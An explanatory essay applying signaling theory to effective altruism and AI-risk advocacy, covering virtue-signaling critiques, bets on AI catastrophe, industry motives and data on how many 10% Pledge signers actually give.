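# Virtue signaling charges and costly commitments in effective altruism and AI safety

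## What makes a signal credible, and what virtue signaling means

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most. Its members give money or working time to causes such as preventing malaria, improving the welfare of farm animals and reducing AI risk, which here means the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Giving What We Can, one of the movement's oldest organisations, asks people to publicly pledge part of their income to charity, most often through its 10% Pledge. Members argue mainly on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, an older site about reasoning where worry about AI was common long before newspapers covered it.

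Critics accuse effective altruists and people who warn about AI risk of virtue signaling, which means acting or speaking in order to appear good to others. Defenders usually point to commitments that seem hard to fake, such as giving away a tenth of one's income or leaving a career. Both the accusation and the defense draw on signaling theory, which economists and biologists developed in the 1970s using examples such as job applicants and peacocks.

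### Job applicants and peacocks

A signal is an observable act from which others infer a trait they cannot see. The economist Michael Spence studied the case of hiring. Workers know more about their own productivity than employers do, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. The claim alone is therefore cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy for the sincere and the insincere to make. A degree can be more informative if productive people find it easier to earn. Some wage premium will then make the degree worth the effort for them but not for anyone else. An employer who pays that premium to graduates ends up with the productive workers, even if the degree taught them nothing useful. Economists had not thought this idea through rigorously before, though it may sound basic, as Econlib's *Michael Spence* concedes. Later researchers applied it well beyond education. For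 example, the Nobel Prize's page on Spence, *A. Michael Spence*, mentions firms that use dividends to show investors that they are profitable.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi studied a similar puzzle in animal displays, such as why a peacock grows a tail that makes it easier to catch. In 1975, he proposed that the tail is a handicap only a fit male can bear, and that peahens can trust it because it is a burden. He later extended this "Handicap Principle" to all honest signals. Many biologists thought a 1990 model by Alan Grafen vindicated it.

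Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that those biologists misread Grafen. In Grafen's model, each addition to the display costs a low-quality male more than it costs a high-quality male. This difference keeps the display honest, and waste plays no part. Penn and Számadó add that later theorists showed that the costs honest signalers actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, and that a difference in benefits can keep a signal honest just as a difference in costs can. They want biologists to abandon Zahavi's principle. For charity, the difference in benefits is the relevant one, because sincere and insincere donors write cheques for the same amount.

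### A gift of $5,000

A costly signal is one that isn't worth sending for people who lack the trait it is meant to show. It separates sincere people from insincere ones when the reward for being believed is greater than the net cost to a sincere person but less than the net cost to an insincere one.

If a sincere donor gives $5,000 and values the good it does at $4,000, the net cost to that donor is $1,000. A faker who places no value on the good bears the full $5,000. Whether each of them would give depends on how much a reputation for generosity is worth.

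| Reputational reward | Sincere donor's gain from giving | Faker's gain from giving | Who gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$500 | −$4,500 | Nobody |
| $3,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 | Only the sincere |
| $6,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | Both |

The gift shows who is sincere at $3,000 but not at $6,000, though the charity gets more money at $6,000. Raising the prestige of giving can thus help the recipients while making it harder to tell which donors are sincere.

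The sincere donor in this example also needs the reward to give. With no audience, the donor would keep the $5,000, because the good it would do is worth only $4,000 to them. Someone who valued the good at $5,500 would give even in secret. A person who does care may therefore give only if they get credit, so knowing that a donor wants credit does not establish whether they also care.

The $6,000 case assumes that the audience keeps giving donors the full reward no matter who gives, but a real audience may notice that fakers are giving too. Suppose half the population is sincere, and people give credit in proportion to their confidence that a donor is sincere. If everyone gives, a donor seems 50% likely to be sincere and gets only $3,000, so fakers lose by giving. They drop out until the reward climbs back to $5,000, where a faker is indifferent. At that point every sincere person gives and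 so does one faker in five, so a donor is five-sixths likely to be sincere and the gift is again informative, though imperfectly.

### How much a signal proves

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a signal is. It is the share of sincere people who send the signal divided by the share of insincere people who send it. If the signal is a donation, and all sincere people donate but only one in five insincere people does, the ratio is 5. If everyone donates, the ratio is 1, and an observer learns nothing about a person's sincerity from their donation.

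To use the ratio, an observer multiplies it by their starting odds. Suppose the observer thinks one in five advocates of a cause is sincere, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that 30% of sincere advocates would sign a lifelong pledge, compared with 3% of insincere ones. The ratio is 10, so the odds that a signer is sincere are 10 to 4, or about 71%. If 90% of sincere advocates and 60% of insincere ones would write a supportive post online, the ratio for a post is 1.5, and seeing one raises the observer's confidence from 20% to only 27%. Not signing the pledge is weak evidence of insincerity, because most sincere advocates don't sign either, and confidence in a non-signer falls only to about 15%. The percentages in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to find.

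The ratio does not include how much the sincere person suffers. Connor Flexman, writing on LessWrong, illustrates this with a painting. Someone who owns an original Picasso can prove it for free by showing it, whereas someone who does not would have to commission an elaborate, expensive copy. Licon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Moral Praise and Moral Criticism*, gives other cases in which the sender need not sacrifice anything. Lifting two hundred pounds overhead proves strength, and anger is hard to fake because it is largely involuntary.

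Sometimes a signal does carry both costs. A peacock's tail shows that the bird can bear the burden of it, and a donor has to give up the money donated. Even then, the size of the cost is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Flexman mentions a person who hates soup kitchens but volunteers at one for many hours to become a politician. The volunteer really does give up those hours, but the prize is big enough to tempt a faker, just as the $6,000 reputation was. Flexman distinguishes this corrupted signal from tweets about the latest crisis, which take so little effort that they hardly signal at all, and from the habit of mentioning one's volunteering record in conversation, which may be annoying but still perfectly good evidence.

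### Displays of belief

Sincerity can mean caring about a cause or believing what one says about it. People can show belief through what the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in 2009 called a credibility-enhancing display, an act that would make little sense unless the person held the belief they profess. In an *Aeon* essay, the philosopher Neil Levy gives the example of an animal that ignores a nearby intruder. Its calm signals to the group that the intruder is harmless, and the others can trust the signal because the animal would be in danger if it were wrong.

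If the animal's belief is correct, acting on it sacrifices nothing, whereas a peacock is burdened by its tail whatever it believes. Similarly, someone who stops paying into a pension because they expect AI to upend the economy within ten years doesn't think they are giving anything up. The act is convincing because it looks ruinous to an onlooker who expects a normal retirement. Many acts are both costly signals of commitment and displays of belief. Levy puts religious fasting and tithing in both categories, since few people would make these sacrifices without expecting to benefit.

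Henrich was mainly interested in how beliefs spread. People more readily copy a belief from someone who acts on it, whether or not the belief is true. Acting on a belief is evidence that the person holds it, but it is evidence that the belief is true only to the extent that the person had good grounds for it.

### Virtue signaling and grandstanding

The everyday accusation of virtue signaling is that someone wants admiration, but Spence's graduates and Zahavi's peacocks can signal without wanting it. Westra, in *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, defines virtue signaling as using moral talk to enhance one's moral reputation, with any wish to contribute sincerely secondary at best. Levy describes the accusation as a charge of hypocrisy, that the accused claims to care about an issue but mainly cares about looking good. Levy also observes that the accusation shifts attention from the moral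 claim to the person making it, which can be a way to avoid answering the claim.

Philosophers have mostly debated a narrower notion, moral grandstanding. In *Moral Grandstanding*, Tosi and Warmke (2016) say that people grandstand when they contribute to public moral discussion to get others to think them morally respectable. In the central cases, this "recognition desire" is a significant part of the speaker's motivation. The test is whether the speaker would be disappointed to learn that nobody had come to think better of them. Tosi and Warmke say typical symptoms include piling on (repeating what others have said to show that one is on the right side) and ramping up (making ever stronger claims to seem more committed than the last speaker). They think grandstanding leads to cynicism and polarization.

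Grandstanding is thus a kind of talk, defined by the speaker's motive. "Virtue signaling" is a looser term that people apply both to speech and to acts such as giving up meat, though seldom to their own. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, a psychological study from 2019, described "virtue signaling" as mostly a term of abuse with virtually no empirical research behind it, and measured grandstanding instead.

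People can want recognition and still mean every word they say. Tosi and Warmke (2020), in *Moralising to Impress*, accept that grandstanders can speak the truth. Fanciullo and Hill, in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, distinguish a "whole-hearted" virtue signaler, who wants credit and believes in the cause, from a "half-hearted" one, who is indifferent to the cause, and a "cold-hearted" one, who does not believe in it. The sincere donor of the $5,000 is whole-hearted. If we extend the disappointment test from talk to gifts, that donor would fail it but would still be sending an honest signal.

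Motives are also hard to see from outside. *Moral Grandstanding and Norms of Moral Discourse* argues that judging others to be grandstanders usually shows a lack of intellectual humility, and that people should respond to the reasons a speaker gives. But people still guess at motives. In the experiments in *Virtue Discounting* (2023), participants saw people who did good in public as less virtuous, suspecting them of seeking a reputation and being less principled. Participants rated them more favourably when they thought the aim was to set an example, and a public pledge can suggest either motive.

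### What the talk is evidence of

Levy and Westra both defend virtue signaling, on different grounds. Levy argues partly that it helps people cooperate. In a large and mobile society nobody can track everyone's reputation, so people need a way to show that they will keep to a moral code, and moral talk serves that purpose as religious observance long has. Levy also argues that virtue signaling provides evidence. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one calculates $43 each and the other $45, each should become less sure. If several competent bystanders also get $43, the friend who said $45 should probably give way. Levy holds that how many people share a view and how confident they are also count as evidence in moral disagreements, so even piling on gives the audience some evidence.

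Westra argues that virtue signalers help to change social norms. People follow many practices because they believe that others follow them and expect the same of them, and a moral argument may not change those beliefs. English gentlemen knew the case against duelling for generations but kept duelling until it became a source of ridicule. Norms change when a few sincere advocates propose a new standard, people who want to look good broadcast it, and a wider public concludes that the rules have changed. Westra's modern example is "flight-shaming", the campaign to make frequent flying embarrassing, which coincided with noticeable drops in air travel in several countries. Westra thinks that exposure keeps hypocrisy in check, because people caught breaking their own rule lose the reputation they wanted.

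Fanciullo and Hill reply that the benefits come from "norm signaling", the expression of commitment to a norm, which a person can do without craving recognition. When that craving does add force, it strengthens whatever the group already favours, good or bad. Their most damaging point is that virtue signalers don't judge independently. They watch each other closely and move towards the popular view, so adding up their voices counts the same evidence several times. The bystanders' matching sums are good evidence because each bystander worked alone. If they had all used the same broken calculator, their agreement would be no better evidence than one answer. Ten independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raise the odds about a thousandfold, while one witness and nine imitators only double them.

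This objection is a serious problem for Levy's argument about bystanders, but much less so for Westra's account of changing norms. If a hundred people repeat a view because their friends approve of it, their agreement is good evidence of that approval, which is all Westra's account requires, but poor evidence that the view is correct. Similarly, widespread alarm about AI risk within one community reliably shows what that community respects, but adds little to the case that the danger is real beyond what its best-informed members have worked out for themselves. Levy has since become warier of a related kind of signaling. *Intellectual Virtue Signaling* (Levy 2023) argues that people who advertise their cleverness do more harm than people who advertise their goodness, because they draw attention away from genuine experts.

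Fanciullo and Hill mainly criticize talk, and they grant that action is harder to fake because it takes time or money. Costly action answers part of their complaint, since a person who gives up a salary is unlikely to be paying lip service. But it doesn't show that people reached their judgments independently. Ten friends who take the same pledge after the same dinner may all be sincere, yet their pledges are closer to one judgment about where the money should go than to ten.

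## The charge that altruism and AI concern are bids for status

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Critics quickly accused them of regulatory capture and virtue signaling, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). These accusations are in tension. Regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, works only if a law passes, while a signer who wants to look good benefits as soon as people read the letter, even if no law follows.

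Other critics suspect that worrying about AI is a way to look clever. The alleged motives are therefore moral status, a reputation for intelligence, and money or power. Evidence against one motive can be evidence for another. For example, supporting a cause that most people find cold and strange is a poor way to seem kind but a good way to seem brilliant.

### Money and power

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, makes the commercial charge most prominently. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He repeated the charge in November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait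 of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sacks argued that big labs can absorb these fixed costs but the makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The writer Cory Doctorow, who doubts that current methods will lead to intelligence at all, calls worry about intelligent AI a distraction at best and "a cynical marketing ploy" at worst (posting as mostlysignssomeportents, 2026, *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*).

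Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had answered earlier attacks by saying Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, meaning those with the most advanced models. The 60-to-90-day wait fits that description because it binds only companies that use their own new models to build better ones. Audits are more ambiguous, and a law that imposed them on every small developer would help Anthropic. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because anyone can download and alter some of them. Sincere and cynical advocates might therefore both want such a law, so supporting it is poor evidence of motive.

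Sacks himself said on a podcast in March 2026 that Anthropic might be acting from ideology and not to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. If so, he is accusing Anthropic of holding the wrong beliefs rather than of faking its concern. Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, also concluded that Clark and Amodei aren't faking, though he bases this on his long experience of corporate spin.

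### Hanson's theory of charity

The economist Robin Hanson has made one of the fullest cases that generosity is a display, and he has made it to effective altruists directly. At one of their conferences, Hanson (2015) asked them to consider whether altruism is anything more than social signaling. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Giving shows other people the donor's wealth, respect for social norms, loyalty to a group, and reassuring feelings about people in pain. It can also assert dominance over the recipients.
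2. Donors who mainly wanted to help would look for the gifts that help most.
3. Most donors don't.
4. Display therefore explains much of giving.

Hanson's example is Alex Grass, the founder of the Rite Aid pharmacy chain, who gave money for hospital wings and lecture halls. Hanson thinks Grass could have done far more good by funding attempts at new products, but most such attempts fail, and donors don't get an opening ceremony for a failed project. The charity evaluator GiveWell found the theory uncomfortably accurate about much of the nonprofit sector. Donors like to give locally, although someone with a lot of spare income probably lives among people who need little help. Foundations try to exist forever, which preserves the founder's name. Even hedge fund managers, who analyse investments for a living, seem to choose charities through social events.

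The last step of the argument is the weak one, because donors who care can still give badly for years. Someone who buys a bad kettle soon finds out, but someone who funds a bad programme usually doesn't, because the recipients live far away and the charity writes the reports. Donors can also both care and want credit, like the sincere donor of the $5,000. The third premise is least true of effective altruists, who define themselves by looking for the gifts that help most. GiveWell replied to Hanson that nobody can dismiss its recommended charities without addressing the specific evidence for them, however broken the sector is.

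Hanson has also used signaling theory to explain why people dislike EA. In 2015 the *Boston Review* published an essay on effective altruism by the philosopher Peter Singer, with replies from eleven people. Hanson counted their complaints in *Effective Altruism Complaints*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Five objected that the people receiving help have no part in the decisions, and three said that charity distracts from political change. Since both complaints apply to nearly all charity, Hanson looked for something else behind them. He concluded that effective altruists show too little empathy. He compared them to a suitor who professes love without much emotion and talks about calculations of how well the couple could live together. Most people would suspect the suitor of wanting sex, money or status.

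One reply supports him. The writer Larissa MacFarquhar said that many people are disturbed by acting on others from so far away that they become abstractions, even if the results are better. The rest of his reading has weaker support. He doubted that the respondents had ever published complaints about charity in general, then acknowledged that one of them, Rob Reich, had. A movement that claims to have found the best way to give also invites objections that a local food bank doesn't. The economist Angus Deaton asked why nobody consults the world's poor about whether they want to take part, and that may have been his actual objection.

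If Hanson is right about the critics, though, it is harder to believe that effective altruists are after ordinary moral status. Someone who wants their neighbours to think them kind would do better to volunteer at a hospice than to fund mosquito nets because of a cost-effectiveness estimate, or to fund research on AI systems that don't exist yet.

Defenders of the charge can answer that the audience is other effective altruists, who admire quantitative analysis. There is some evidence of social pressure inside the group. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* describes interviews with people who expect superintelligent AI soon and stay calm about it. A reader responded that many people feel strong social pressure to tell others, and themselves, that little time is left. Status within the group can explain why members adopt its priorities, and why they might hold them with more confidence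 than is warranted. It explains less well why anyone adopted those priorities before the group existed.

### Cleverness and convenience

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, has asked what determines the balance between intelligence signaling and virtue signaling. Dai thinks civilization depends heavily on the useful side effects of both, and that too much of either can be disastrous. One of Dai's hypotheses is that a society prizes intelligence when it faces an outside threat and needs competent people, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. That might explain why displays of intelligence still count so much among effective altruists and on LessWrong, where people feel threatened by AI. A commenter added that a society worried about betrayal from within prizes virtue, which people show through loyalty. People who want to look intelligent often do it by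 disagreeing with their group.

Dai later noticed that the theory also applies to AI research. Much of the interest in building AI comes from intellectual curiosity, which may have evolved partly as a way to show off intelligence. On this view, the people warning about AI are trying to add virtue signaling to a field that has too little of it. Dai had known about both subjects for two decades and was surprised to have missed the connection.

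The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is much less sympathetic, thinks that people who fear AI catastrophe stack one dubious assumption on another until their conclusions no longer rest on experience. He calls this an occupational hazard of a community that prides itself on brainpower. A group that rewards ingenuity probably produces too many ingenious arguments. But Dai's version of the theory applies as much to the people building AI as to those worried about it, so it doesn't help an outsider decide which of them to believe.

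Another suspicion is that worrying about AI is convenient. An anonymous critic within EA circles found it odd that a movement popular in Silicon Valley had decided that computers were among humanity's biggest problems, and that people could help by taking comfortable jobs there and donating. The critic wrote that if the trendy jobs were in potato farming, some effective altruists would be warning about tubers. A defender replied that most of the best-known worriers weren't computer scientists, and that AI risk is a terrible excuse for a career in AI because it implies that ordinary AI work makes things worse.

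The second half of that reply is less convincing now. Many people who fear AI work at the companies building it, reasoning that someone will build it anyway and that it should be someone careful. They may be right, but these jobs also pay well. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalls that people worried about safety advised him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he didn't. Following both pieces of advice would have been very profitable. People now give up much less by holding the belief than they once did, so holding it is weaker evidence of sincerity.

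### Bets on catastrophe

Critics also argue that people who worry about AI don't live as if they believe what they say. The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom suspected that the belief had no effect on how he lived. In *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026), Matt Ball makes the same complaint about AI "Doomers" in general, and compares them to believers who expect heaven but don't look forward to dying.

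The economist Tyler Cowen has turned the suspicion into an investment challenge. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he told people worried about AI to bet on falling prices by shorting some markets, or to bet on volatility. If they expect no fall before the world ends, he argued, they are predicting that their own arguments will never persuade investors. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if the market falls below a set price and are cheap when that price is far below today's. Cowen thinks many bad scenarios include a frightening period in which the owner could cash in before everyone dies.

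The journalist Tom Chivers had told Cowen that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Shorting the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Yglesias agrees, and says he knows safety advocates who recommend betting on a sharp rise in the stock market. The opposite bet suits someone who thinks AI is a bubble. Chivers's answer also addresses Cowen's point about persuasion, because investors can accept the whole argument and still buy shares to profit from the boom.

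Cowen's puts could still make sense as insurance, depending on the details. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and thinks half of the catastrophes would begin with a crash slow enough to profit from. The puts would then pay off in 5% of futures. At $5,000 a year, they would cost $50,000 over ten years, so they would have to pay about $1 million to break even, ignoring ordinary crashes. Someone with these beliefs could reasonably decline to buy them.

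Interest rates may offer a better test. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction, because people who expect to be much richer or dead have less reason to save. They infer from low rates that markets reject forecasts of such AI within ten years. Low rates are evidence against those forecasts, but they reflect what investors as a whole expect and are little help in judging whether a particular person worried about AI is sincere.

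A direct bet on extinction is possible if the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on AI catastrophe. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface.

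Yudkowsky commented under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky wanted to use Caplan's winning streak for the world's benefit. On its financial terms alone, the bet looks like evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. At a real interest rate of 2%, a certain debt of $200 due in thirteen years is worth about $155 today, so accepting $100 for it makes financial sense only to someone who sees at least a 35% chance of never having to pay. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles by 2030. Readers called it a loan, and one pointed out that such a small sum was hardly costly.

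Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second taker, Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. This bet has less than four years to run, so by the same calculation the break-even chance of doom is about 46%. Caplan added that people who took their pessimism seriously would be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing so.

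LessWrong users reply that winnings are worthless after extinction, and that paying the pessimist first only partly solves this. The money helps only if the pessimist spends it, but a pessimist who has to keep enough in reserve to repay double has less to spend than before. Colbourn had this problem with a larger bet, in which the optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. A commenter told him that he would do better to donate directly than to lock up twice the sum. He was still willing to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if he lost, which is hard to explain unless he believes what he says.

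Timing is another difficulty, since someone who bets on collapse by 2030 loses everything if AI brings a boom first and disaster in 2032. People also sensibly plan for the futures in which they survive. If there is a 95% chance that the universe will vanish overnight, savings are useful only in the other 5%, but they are as useful as ever in that case. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks catastrophe very likely, similarly advises readers of *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* to keep saving and to avoid most debt, because they may well still be alive when it comes due. He accepts that when people say the world is definitely about to end, it is fair to check whether they act on it. Bloom's professor, at 99%, comes close to saying that, but most people who worry about AI give much lower odds.

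Behaviour is also weaker evidence of belief than the critics assume. Research cited by one LessWrong user suggests that people with a fatal diagnosis change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs and moderate shifts in giving and investment. If so, carrying on as before is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe the danger is real. Some people who worry about AI do act differently. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a workplace where everyone contributes the minimum because they doubt they will live to need more.

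Bets on events expected before any catastrophe avoid several of these problems. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, put $10,000 into *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and his partners win if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They get odds of 4 to 1, so the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance is above 20%. It shows a real expectation of upheaval, but an optimist about AI could have made the same bet.

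### Two decades of saying the same thing

In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic revived the argument, the software engineer Sean Goedecke responded to the claim that warnings about AI's dangers are publicity. His essay *They really do think AI might kill everyone* points out that Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, and that people in Yudkowsky's circle have been explaining their reasons for more than two decades, "even when it was complete science fiction to talk about AI at all". He thinks they have earned the right to be taken as sincere. Goedecke has no stake in vindicating them, since he finds the danger too silly to believe.

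This is better evidence than any of the bets. In 2008 a faker had little to gain from warning about superintelligence, which brought ridicule from most people and admiration from a few hundred blog readers. That admiration could have conferred some status, but hardly enough to explain twenty years of work. The argument applies only to people who were involved then. Yudkowsky's record isn't evidence that someone who took up the cause in 2025, with a salary from an AI company, is sincere.

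### Motive and truth

Proving that people warn about AI to gain status wouldn't change how dangerous AI is. A person who warns of a fire to get attention may still have seen smoke. Mowshowitz rejects the common slide from "nobody will bet their life on this" to "I can ignore it", because a risk doesn't go away when the people describing it behave inconsistently. Sincerely acting on a belief doesn't show that it is true, either. He recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation who planned for nuclear war skipped their retirement contributions, and the war they expected never came.

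Motives do matter when an audience can only take someone's word for a claim. Few outsiders can judge a forecast of extinction for themselves, so they have reason to discount one from a person who profits from it. They have much less reason to discount a claim that others can check. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that experts judged the attack to need impractical amounts of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group. The cryptographers could assess the attack without deciding whether Anthropic wanted the publicity.

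Critics can likewise object to the movement's influence without accusing anyone of insincerity. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, says his friends in the movement have at least as much integrity as he does, and he doesn't think their stated aims are generally malign. He still wants checks on their growing power over AI, because he thinks they are good at quantifying their uncertainty but bad at doubting the framework they use to do it. If he is right, their sincerity makes the problem worse, since sincere people are harder to talk out of their views.

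## Giving as evidence: the 10% Pledge and earning to give

People who take Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge promise to give at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities until they retire. The organisation, which began in 2009, reached 10,000 pledgers in 2025, according to its *Strengthening foundations & accelerating growth* (2026).

The pledge's terms are loose. The 10% applies to lifetime income, so a pledger can give 5% one year and make it up later, and someone with no income owes nothing at the time. This matters to students, who made up about half of the early pledgers, as Alyssa Vance, a critic of the pledge, recalled on the EA Forum. Pledgers don't have to report their donations, and they can resign, after which Giving What We Can stops counting their pledge as active. Rob Wiblin, a longtime effective altruist, said he would un-take the pledge if he stopped believing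 that giving 10% was the best choice. Vance objected that the pledge is worded as a lifetime commitment and doesn't mention leaving.

Signing the 10% Pledge costs nothing on the day. It mainly burdens people who intend to keep their word, whereas a costly signal should be harder for insincere people to send. Many pledgers also display the pledge's emblem, an orange diamond, beside their names online, which only requires changing a username. By contrast, someone who has given a tenth of a steady income for ten years has given away a full year's pay.

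### How many pledgers give

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, looked at how many pledgers record donations with the organisation. The fitted curve for this share starts at 59.4% in the first year, drops quickly, and levels off at about 28%. Five years after signing, about 30% of pledgers still record a gift. Those who record donations give about $8,500 a year on average. The percentages count gifts of any size, so they don't show how many pledgers give the full 10%.

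A missing record doesn't show that someone has stopped giving. Several pledgers have said on the EA Forum that they give without bothering to report it, one of them for most of a decade. Whitfield's team therefore surveyed people who had recorded nothing in 2023. Of the 48 who answered, 28 had given to highly effective charities that year. Unrecorded gifts averaged $4,500 per respondent. If all of the roughly 5,300 non-recorders had given as much on average, Giving What We Can would have missed almost $25 million in donations. That seemed implausible, and only about a tenth of the people surveyed had replied.

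The team then contacted 50 people who hadn't answered the first survey, and followed up with 25 of them on LinkedIn. Six reported a figure for 2023, and none of them had given anything to highly effective charities. Two others thought they had given but didn't say how much.

About 65% of the people who had pledged before 2023 recorded no gift that year. If everyone who ignored the first survey gave nothing, only about 5% of those who recorded no gift actually gave. That adds about 3 percentage points to the 35% who recorded a gift, for a total of just under 40%. Whitfield says about 40% of pledgers gave, but a few lines later mistakenly says 40% did not, when that figure should be about 60%.

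The estimate depends heavily on six people. If the two vaguer respondents did give, and all eight were typical of those who ignored the first survey, the share of pledgers who gave would be a little over half. But some of the recorded gifts may never have happened. Until recently, a pledger who entered a recurring donation and later stopped paying it was still recorded as a donor until they cancelled the entry.

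A year without giving doesn't necessarily break the pledge, because the pledger may have had no income or be saving up for a larger gift. Some donors give every other year for tax reasons. Most people who answered the follow-up survey said they lacked income or intended to give later. Whitfield suspects, though, that people who still mean to keep the pledge were more likely to answer. He thinks a meaningful share of those who didn't give may have abandoned it.

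Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had estimated, though those who stay give more over time. People who take a temporary pledge before the lifetime one are much more likely to stick with it. In February 2026, Giving What We Can said it could see the donations of only about 30% of its pledgers. It had weak evidence that many of the others weren't meeting the pledge, and weaker, anecdotal evidence that many were.

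These numbers led to an argument about how the organisation advertises itself. Its website described a "giving community" that included 9,840 lifetime members. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, thought readers would infer that the vast majority of those members were keeping their pledges, when the true share might be a third. He suggested saying only that 9,840 people had pledged. Aidan Whitfield replied that the original sentence was accurate and was not a claim about fulfilment, and that he saw no reason to think a typical reader would assume 90% were giving. The original sentence was true, but Grilo's version was just as impressive and harder to misread.

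### What a signature adds

A long record of giving can be stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature on the 10% Pledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with even odds that someone sincerely wants to help others, and that sincere people are three times as likely as insincere ones to sign. A signature raises the observer's confidence to 75%. If a long record of giving is six times as common among sincere signers as among insincere ones, seeing such a record raises that confidence to about 95%.

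Failing to find a record proves much less, for the same reason that not signing does: many sincere people have no record to show.

A pledge's strength as evidence also depends on the people around the signer. Almost all of Giving What We Can's staff have taken the pledge, so it does little to distinguish one employee from another. Partnerships with like-minded organisations and booths at effective altruism conferences brought in about 30% of new pledges in 2025. Someone who signs at a booth has an approving audience close by, and so has more to gain from pretending to be committed than someone whose friends find the pledge eccentric.

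### Giving in public

People often admire secret donors more than open ones. Wiblin has argued that this does harm, because secrecy reduces discussion of which causes are most valuable and puts generosity at a disadvantage against things that are always visible, such as cars, holidays and degrees. He wrote that someone who really cared about helping would mention their giving whenever they could get away with it, to draw attention to the cause and prompt others to join in.

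Robin Hanson responded on his blog by explaining why people admire anonymous giving. He argued that we want to know how our friends would treat us when we can't see them or can't repay them. Someone who secretly helps strangers has shown some willingness to help in both situations. Anonymity might leave the needy worse off, but Hanson thinks most people don't care much about them anyway. A commenter objected that some people do care, and that the best charities are so much more effective than typical ones that even a few extra donors would justify seeming rude.

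Hanson's theory requires that someone eventually discover the secret gift, since otherwise it can't impress anyone. A gift discovered after many years is unusually good evidence of sincerity, because few fakers would wait that long for credit they might never receive. The evidence is much weaker if the donor arranged the discovery.

The political theorist Martin Jacobson gave a tenth of his income for two years before he signed the 10% Pledge. He had kept quiet because he didn't want to seem a self-righteous braggart, and went public because he decided that silence wasted a chance to influence others. Signing added little evidence of his sincerity beyond the two years of giving, though most readers have only his word that he gave.

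The orange diamond provoked a similar argument on the EA Forum. One user said it felt like virtue signaling, since most people there already knew about the pledge. Another replied that norms change only when people publicly support them, and that there is nothing insincere about signaling support for a good norm. A third worried that if 90% of users displayed the diamond, the rest would feel pressured. The second user accepted that any norm creates pressure, but thought an icon created very little, and that too few effective altruists pledging was a bigger risk than too many.

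If the defenders succeed, the diamond will become less informative, as the $5,000 gift did when the reward for giving was too high. For now, some pledgers hold back. One who wasn't currently giving 10% said that promoting the pledge wouldn't feel authentic. If many others feel the same way, the diamond is better evidence than you'd expect from something that takes so little effort to display.

Giving What We Can's *Want to increase the impact of your donations?* emphasises commitment, community and culture as reasons for pledging. It doesn't list proving sincerity as a reason. The commitment argument draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of precommitment, which means making it harder for your future self to give up on a goal. People who doubt their own willpower have the most to gain from this. If one of them lapses three years after signing, the pledge has failed to bind them, but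 they may have been entirely sincere when they signed.

A pledge can also spread a norm whatever the signer's motives, because each new name makes the practice look more normal. Whitfield estimates from surveys that pledgers would not have given about a third of their donations without Giving What We Can. The pledge and the organisation's other work therefore seem to change behaviour, but most of the money would have gone to charity anyway, and for many pledgers signing mainly makes an existing commitment visible.

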